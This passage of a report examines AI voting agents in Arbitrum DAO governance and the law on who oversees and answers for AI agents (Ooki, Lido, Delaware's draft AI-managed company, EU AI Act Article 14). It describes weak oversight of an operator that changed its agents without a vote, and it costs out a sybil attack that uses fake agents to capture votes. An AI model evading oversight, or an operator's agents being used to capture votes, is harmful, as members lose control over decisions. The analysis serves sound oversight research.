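Delegates worried that the pool could decide close votes. Event Horizon offered to make the pool abstain from contentious votes that it was likely to decide. The team wrote that this, together with the signers' veto, would reduce the risk to the DAO to "effectively zero".

Abstaining from contentious votes would have removed most of the pool's purpose. Event Horizon had asked for 7 million ARB so that small holders could influence decisions, and they would have had no influence if the pool abstained whenever its vote would matter. Someone at Event Horizon would also have had to judge which votes were contentious, a power that the original mandate gave to the committee.

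The pool could still have helped proposals reach quorum, because abstentions count towards quorum in at least some of Arbitrum's polls. Several delegates came to value the pool mainly for this help with quorum.

### L2BEAT asks the DAO to decide

L2BEAT, which researches networks like Arbitrum and votes as a delegate, had supported the original experiment. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave members three options. They could accept the change to agents and either keep the delegation at 7 million ARB or cut it to 100,000 ARB, or they could end the delegation. L2BEAT had not seen the pool bring in many new participants, and thought the DAO should ratify such a large change. It preferred 100,000 ARB because this was about as much as some active delegates had but was unlikely to decide a vote.

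Event Horizon supported the proposal and left the amount to the delegates. It called the cut a transitional step and expected members to reconsider the size of the delegation once it finished its plan for agents.

Delegates had trouble judging the experiment. Before the poll opened, some asked for the promised reports, including the number of active voters on each proposal and a breakdown by token holdings. A reply in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* directed them to the half-way report. That report gave averages but no such breakdown, so members couldn't tell whether the pool had attracted small holders or people who already had influence.

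The number of people behind the agents was unclear. SEEDGov, a group that votes as a delegate, compared the 187 active agents of spring 2025 with the 18 people who had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. Another group, itself part of the pool, couldn't say how many of its 212 votes came from people giving instructions. Entropy, which helps run the DAO's treasury programme, reviewed the data and found low participation and weak protection against sybil attacks.

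No one could settle these questions from the record, because a vote signed by the platform looks the same whether the owner has read the proposal or forgotten about the agent. Event Horizon could have published how many owners had messaged their agent in the previous month, which would have measured participation better than the number of votes.

### The argument about quorum

Some delegates wanted to keep the 7 million ARB in use, whatever they thought of the agents. Arbitrum was struggling to reach quorum for changes to its constitution, and a separate proposal would lower that quorum from 5% to 4.5% of the votable tokens. JoJo, a delegate who disliked the agents, at first favoured leaving the delegation in place because removing it would cancel out at least a quarter of the benefit of the lower quorum.

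If the pool's 7 million ARB was a quarter of the half-point quorum reduction, the full 5% quorum was about 280 million ARB, and the pool supplied only 2.5% of it. The pool's votes could decide whether a proposal near the threshold reached quorum, but automatic votes were weak evidence of members' interest, and other delegates could replace them. FranklinDAO suggested dividing the tokens among people who had voted in more than about 75% of recent polls, with at most 500,000 ARB each. JoJo later decided that the two problems were separate, and *June 2025 voting* (2025) records a vote for the reduction.

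Members also disagreed about how many votes it should take to cancel the delegation. One delegate argued that cancelling should require at least the 3% quorum that applied when the DAO approved the pool, since otherwise a small group could undo any programme. L2BEAT considered this reasonable but knew of no formal requirement. The original mandate specified only that a Snapshot poll would be enough.

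The delegate's argument is stronger for grants than for borrowed votes, because people who receive money hire staff and make plans, while a borrower loses little by giving votes back. Event Horizon kept its grant whatever happened to the delegation. If revoking an agent's votes takes as high a turnout as granting them did, low turnout lets the agent keep them.

### Votes for sale

LobbyFi is a market where holders offer their voting power and buyers pay to direct it in a particular vote. In April 2025, a buyer used it to direct 19.3 million ARB for 5 ETH, then about $10,000. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), this helped the buyer's candidate win a seat on a committee that oversees part of the DAO's work. *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread on vote buying, recounts that LobbyFi had considered it safe to sell votes in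 that election because the Arbitrum Foundation had approved the candidates beforehand. In CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, LobbyFi defended itself by pointing out that it publishes its prices and gives others time to respond.

When the DAO came to vote on Event Horizon, LobbyFi asked delegates whether it should stay out, because some people saw the two as rivals. It planned to sell the votes at an immediate purchase price of 2.5 ETH unless someone gave a strong reason not to. L2BEAT's representative saw no valid reason to prevent the sale, and didn't mind if the pool's users bought votes together to keep their delegation. An agent's operator could also have bought the votes, and might have found 2.5 ETH a small price if its income depended on renewal.

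Fake agents could have been an even cheaper way to gain influence. If 200 genuine agents had split 120 to 80 on a proposal, an attacker who added 41 fake agents to the losing side would have controlled the votes of all 7 million ARB. Event Horizon put the cost of an early pass at about $3, so 41 passes would have cost about $123, or $18 per million ARB, compared with $520 per million in the LobbyFi purchase. The main obstacle would have been getting the fake agents past the identity and address checks.

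### The cut and what followed

The pool voted on its own delegation, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for no change, three for ending it and one abstention. Under the pool's winner-take-all rule, this committed all 7 million ARB to the cut. The agents may have been following Event Horizon, which had endorsed the cut on the forum they read, so the vote is weak evidence that they put their owners' judgement ahead of the pool's interests. A stricter DAO would have excluded these tokens, since they belonged to the treasury and the pool had a stake in the result.

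The poll closed in early June 2025 with the most votes for the cut and more than 3% of votable tokens cast. According to an update in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the MSS then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

The MSS, which had the power to stop a bad vote by the pool, closed the same month, three months before the delegation was due to end. In *Wind Down the MSS + Transfer Payment Responsibilities to the Arbitrum Foundation*, a delegate complained of "paying 12 people to click approve on things that are already pre-approved". MSS signers transferred the remaining 100,000 ARB to the foundation, which confirms that the rest had left their wallet. In its first report on these funds, the Arbitrum Foundation (2025) accounted for the tokens but did not mention the veto over the pool's votes.

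The one-year term ended in September 2025, but the delegation continued. Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) still listed it as active on 31 March 2026 and did not mention a renewal. Under the original mandate, the delegation would lapse unless members voted to renew it, but no software enforced this, so somebody had to end it manually. The amount delegated was small by then, and perhaps nobody thought it worth the trouble.

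Event Horizon had argued that agents, once created, would keep voting "in perpetuity". In late 2025, the pool was casting more votes than ever, including 381 on Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury Strategies*. By March 2026, it was down to two votes, both in favour, on Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio*. Those two votes controlled as much ARB as 385 had a few months earlier. Hundreds of owners are unlikely to have dismissed their agents in three months. More likely, the operator stopped running them or something broke, but neither explanation is confirmed. Between April and June 2026, the Arbitrum Foundation ended the delegation and returned the last 100,000 ARB to the treasury.

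The DAO seems never to have adopted Event Horizon's larger plan, the Agentic Governance Initiative (AGI). The plan included agents that would imitate leading delegates, debate proposals with one another and score grant applications. Some delegates welcomed the tools but objected to giving one supplier so much of the DAO's delegated voting power. Others asked for audits of the agents' behaviour and a reliable way to override them. Event Horizon formed a working group, revised the draft and invited feedback in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*. It had promised a Snapshot vote to endorse the plan, but there is no sign that one took place.

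### Who had control

Arbitrum's members used their authority to change the outcome. About two weeks after L2BEAT opened the discussion, the poll had closed and the MSS was returning most of the tokens. Members also needed no technical knowledge to judge whether the agents still fitted the mandate.

For roughly three months, agents directed 7 million ARB under a mandate written for people. No rule required a vote when the operator, Event Horizon (EH), changed the system, so the DAO depended on a volunteer, L2Beat, for oversight. A delegate who voted to end the delegation wrote that it "shouldn't have to fall to L2Beat to hold EH accountable". A clause suspending the delegation after any major change would have put the burden on Event Horizon.

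Members met the information condition least well. They could see every vote the pool cast but not whose wishes each vote expressed. Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent users better than ten people voting for themselves. It published no measurement of that accuracy, and proposed to treat continued use of an agent as evidence that its owner was satisfied. Continued use is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy because people rarely correct their agents, as happened on the Habermolt platform.

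The pool's users had less control than the DAO's members. They could instruct their agents, but Event Horizon held the keys, ran the model and could freeze any agent it considered suspicious. A user who disagreed with a freeze could appeal on the forum, but could not take the vote elsewhere because the tokens belonged to the DAO. It is unclear how well the agents' votes reflected their users' reasons. Event Horizon could have tested this easily by reversing a user's stated preferences, rerunning old proposals and counting how many votes changed.

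Answerability was mixed. Event Horizon was easy to identify, replied to critics and accepted the cut. But it had already received its grant, and the mandate set no penalty for changing the experiment without permission. One participant in the later discussion complained that the pool's conduct in a grants-programme election had affected the participant's team, even after the participant had raised the matter. According to the participant, Event Horizon decided to stay out of future elections. That was a sensible response, but the operator made the decision without the members choosing it.

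A single case cannot show how often agents misrepresent people, or whether the agents made Arbitrum's decisions better or worse. Because the operator cooperated, it also cannot show what happens when an operator resists. It does show that turnout figures can multiply without any evidence that more people are paying attention, and that a DAO can let a written expiry date pass. Either problem could arise with a much larger delegation.

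### Live agents in other DAOs

Besides Arbitrum, Event Horizon supports other DAOs including Optimism, Uniswap, Compound, zkSync, Gitcoin and ShapeShift, according to its documentation, which describes the same winner-take-all vote for all of them. On Uniswap's forum, Event Horizon introduced itself as a delegate "now governed entirely through Agentic voting" and claimed to have mobilised more than $500 million of voting power over about 700 proposals. That total is cumulative, so tokens that vote on ten proposals count ten times, and it doesn't measure how well the agents represented anyone.

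Optimism's foundation instead invited several teams to develop AI delegates, according to x23.ai, one of the teams it chose. With several suppliers, a DAO can compare agents on the same proposals, and a fault in one system affects only part of the delegated votes. x23.ai recommended that Arbitrum also divide its voting power among competing providers and judge them much as it judges human delegates, by participation, contribution and alignment with the DAO's mission. Participation would be a poor basis for comparing the agents, since any agent that is running can vote on every proposal. x23.ai gave no results from Optimism.

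## What the law says about who must oversee an agent and who is liable

Event Horizon faced no penalty for changing Arbitrum's experiment without permission. If its agents had cost other people money, those people would have needed someone to claim against. Meaningful human control includes having an identifiable person who answers for the system, and a gate or a review does not by itself make anyone answerable. A signer with the time and skill to stop a bad payment may still approve it if carelessness has no consequences. The law can impose consequences, but courts have only begun to decide who in a DAO should bear them.

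### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued it in September 2022. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) lists three alleged violations: offering this trading outside a registered exchange, doing work that only registered brokers may do, and failing to check customers' identities.

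The Ooki DAO never responded to the lawsuit brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). On 8 June 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment, in which a court accepts the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts because the defendant has not contested them. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading and registration, according to the CFTC (2023). The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company, so the CFTC could sue the group as a whole. The judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* is against the DAO alone and does not settle whether any member has to pay. Legal experts told Blockworks that a default judgment has limited value as precedent (*Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*).

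The law firm Proskauer notes that the CFTC's 2022 settlement with the platform's founders had also treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. The CFTC had gone further there by counting token holders who had voted as the association's members. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from voting.

The Lido case addressed in more detail who belongs to a DAO. Lido pools customers' ether, uses it to help verify Ethereum transactions, and keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities, and sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

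Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido DAO was such a partnership. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them, and that partner may then seek contributions from the others.

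A company called Dolphin argued that Lido was only software running without human management. Judge Chhabria rejected this because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. A DAO that gave most of this work to AI agents might make the same argument, although people would still have set it up and expect the profits.

The court kept three of the investment firms in the case because the complaint plausibly alleged that they took part in governance. It dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that the firm bought tokens and that Lido valued its expertise.

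This was a ruling on motions to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that the complaint was true. In *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*, Qureshi reports that a lawyer at the venture firm a16z's crypto arm warned that even a forum post could now bring liability. But a16z was a defendant, and a lawyer quoted by DL News pointed out that the decision only lets the case proceed and sets no precedent. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that the court ruled in September 2025 that the defendants had waived any right to arbitration. That ruling did not decide whether Lido is a partnership.

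Chhabria did not decide whether the partners were only the founders, everyone who had voted, or every holder. Samuels claimed only that large holders able to take a meaningful part in the business were partners. On that theory, a small holder who never votes faces little risk of liability, while a large holder who questions an agent's operator and votes on the agent's mandate faces more. The law may therefore penalise the members whom scheduled reviews depend on.

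Neither case addressed personal voting agents, which would give a long voting record to a holder who had never voted before. Under Samuels's theory, this would matter little if she held few tokens. But if everyone who votes is a partner, she could become liable for debts as a partner through votes her agent cast without her reading them.

### What a legal wrapper changes

A legal wrapper is a company or association that a DAO forms to own its assets and sign contracts. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests a wrapper as the remedy for the liability exposure in the Lido case. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. Since 2024, it has also recognised a nonprofit association for DAOs with at least 100 members. The association can do business but cannot pay dividends.

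In either form, the entity owes the debts, and members do not have to pay them merely because they are members. Someone who has lost money can also sue a named legal entity, which has money if it owns the treasury. But a wrapper does not excuse people's own wrongdoing, so a signer who knowingly approves a fraudulent payment can still be liable for it.

The wrapper also has to cover the activity that caused the harm. Lido's founders had formed companies, but these ran a website, and their legal documents insisted that they did not control Lido. Chhabria found that these companies did not defeat the claim that Lido was a partnership. A DAO could make the same mistake by forming a company to employ its staff while five signers keep the treasury in an account that the company neither owns nor controls.

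### Delaware's company managed by an agent

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, has drafted a form of company whose manager is an AI agent. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) traces the work to a resolution of the state legislature. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who runs the software company Norm Ai, presented the new form of company in Fortune (2026) as a way to make agents' conduct traceable and accountable.

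*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from the Delaware House of Representatives, would let an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, for any lawful purpose except banking. The agent would run the business "without routine human supervision or intervention", within a written statement of purpose. A state committee would admit companies to a 30-month trial, in which each test could last up to 24 months.

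Few people would have to stay involved. Each AIC would have one member, which owns and funds it. In the trial, the member must be an entity, but it must name individuals whom the state and litigants can contact. The member must also be able to shut the agent down, and must run the business itself if the company loses its agent. Nobody has to approve or read the agent's decisions, though the agent must document every action in a signed record.

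Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose its member's name and contact details, the end date of the test, where to complain, and the legal protections that the AIC and its member have. Its name would also have to show that it is an AIC. Much of what it submits to the state would be exempt from public-records law, as Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

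If the agent causes harm, the AIC pays. The draft presumes that an agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen, so a victim would not have to work out what happened inside a language model. The member is generally not liable if the company had adequate capital at the time, but is liable if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

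Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But the capital rules may weaken it. The company's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the state, the member must make up any shortfall, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $500,000 in assets incurs a liability of $900,000. It would need more than $1 million in assets, so the member would owe more than $500,000. Under another clause, the member is not liable for the company's debts merely because it is the member, and a court would have to reconcile that clause with the duty to make up the shortfall.

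### Whether a DAO could use it

The member of an AIC must be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company, so neither a DAO with no legal entity nor a Wyoming company could be the member. A DAO could form a Delaware company, have it follow the DAO's votes, and make it the AIC's sole member. Token holders would then depend on whoever ran that company, since only the member could sue on the AIC's behalf.

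The trial would also suit few DAOs. An AIC in the trial may test its agent only in business with other entities, so the agent could not pay grants to individuals. The AIC would also have to make its disclosures before each new relationship, which is hard when the other side is a smart contract or an anonymous address.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in the US Congress, asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan, including its safety assessments and industry's role. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports his concern that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". Comer warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on states' AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes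 on’* quotes Patibanda-Sanchez's earlier response to similar criticism: "We’re trying to define where exactly liability lands."

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* raises concerns about a conflict of interest, because an official who would run the programme wrote the plan for it with the founder of the firm building it. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the Delaware bill was still waiting, as of 30 November, for the legislature to return in January 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house to pass.

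### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers oversight itself in more detail than these American rules. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

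These duties cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, policing and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. An agent that pays a DAO's suppliers or votes on its fees falls into neither group. The list also includes systems meant to influence elections and referendums, but this most naturally means public ones. The Act's duties on users also don't apply to personal, non-professional use, which may include a member's own voting agent. A lending DAO whose agent scored individual borrowers would be much more likely to fall within Article 14.

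The duties are not yet in force. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### A wrongful payment with three signatures

Suppose a lending DAO's agent receives a forged invoice and proposes to pay $900,000 out of customers' deposits. Three of the five signers approve the payment, and the other two never look at it. The money is gone, and the customers want it back.

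| Legal setting | Whom the customers could sue | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| No legal entity | The DAO, its partners, and the three signers for carelessness | Who is a partner, and whether signers owe customers a duty of care |
| DAO company or nonprofit association | The entity, and the signers for their own wrongdoing | How much care signers owe, and whether the entity controls the account |
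| Delaware AIC, if enacted | The AIC, its member in some cases, and possibly the signers | Whether the gate is allowed, and how far the capital duty reaches |
| EU AI Act | Nobody under the Act itself, which relies on fines | Who would pay a fine if the DAO had no legal entity |

Without a wrapper, the closest precedent is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which customers sued for negligence after losing cryptocurrency in a phishing attack. In March 2023, a California court let their claim proceed on the theory that the DAO was a partnership. If the five signers were partners too, the two who never looked could owe as much as the three who approved. In practice, the customers would pursue partners who were identifiable and had money. A partner who paid the full $900,000 could claim contributions from the others, but only those she could find.

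If people must approve every payment, they are arguably supervising the agent routinely, and it might no longer meet the Delaware draft's definition of an AI agent. A DAO might therefore have to require signatures only for unusual payments. The draft requires an AIC to cover certain legal costs of its member but does not mention signers.

If the $900,000 had belonged to the DAO instead of its customers, its members would have suffered the loss. A DAO set up as a company or association could sue its signers for breaking any duties its rules gave them. In a partnership, members would be suing one another. The customers or the DAO might also have a claim against the agent's developer, depending on the contract and on whether the developer knew of the weakness.

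### Whether signers should be liable

The argument for making signers liable is that they now have little to lose by approving a payment. Liability could make a signer as strict as the reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example, whose false approval rate fell from 96% to 19% when a wrongful approval was treated as 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. She might also take more time over each payment, which could make her better at judging them.

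But she would then also refuse 19% of good payments. If a wrongful approval cost her 1,000 times as much, she would approve 1.4% of bad payments but refuse 66% of good ones, so the agent would be almost useless.

Liability could also drive away competent people. A signer who earns $10,000 a year and has a 1% annual chance of owing $2 million faces an expected cost of $20,000 a year, twice her pay. Those still willing to serve might be people whom no court could find, or who had too little money to be worth suing. No study has measured either effect on DAO signers, so it is uncertain which is larger. As a sensible compromise, the DAO could insure signers against honest mistakes, withhold pay from those who approve without checking, and leave any who commit fraud fully liable.

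Courts would still need a way to tell a careful signer from a careless one. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter by a lawyer who drafts Delaware company agreements, suggests that activity logs and lawyers' approval of important transactions could persuade a court that an AIC's member had exercised oversight. If a signature alone were enough, companies would have an incentive to collect signatures even if nobody read the transactions. A short record of what each signer checked and how would be better evidence.
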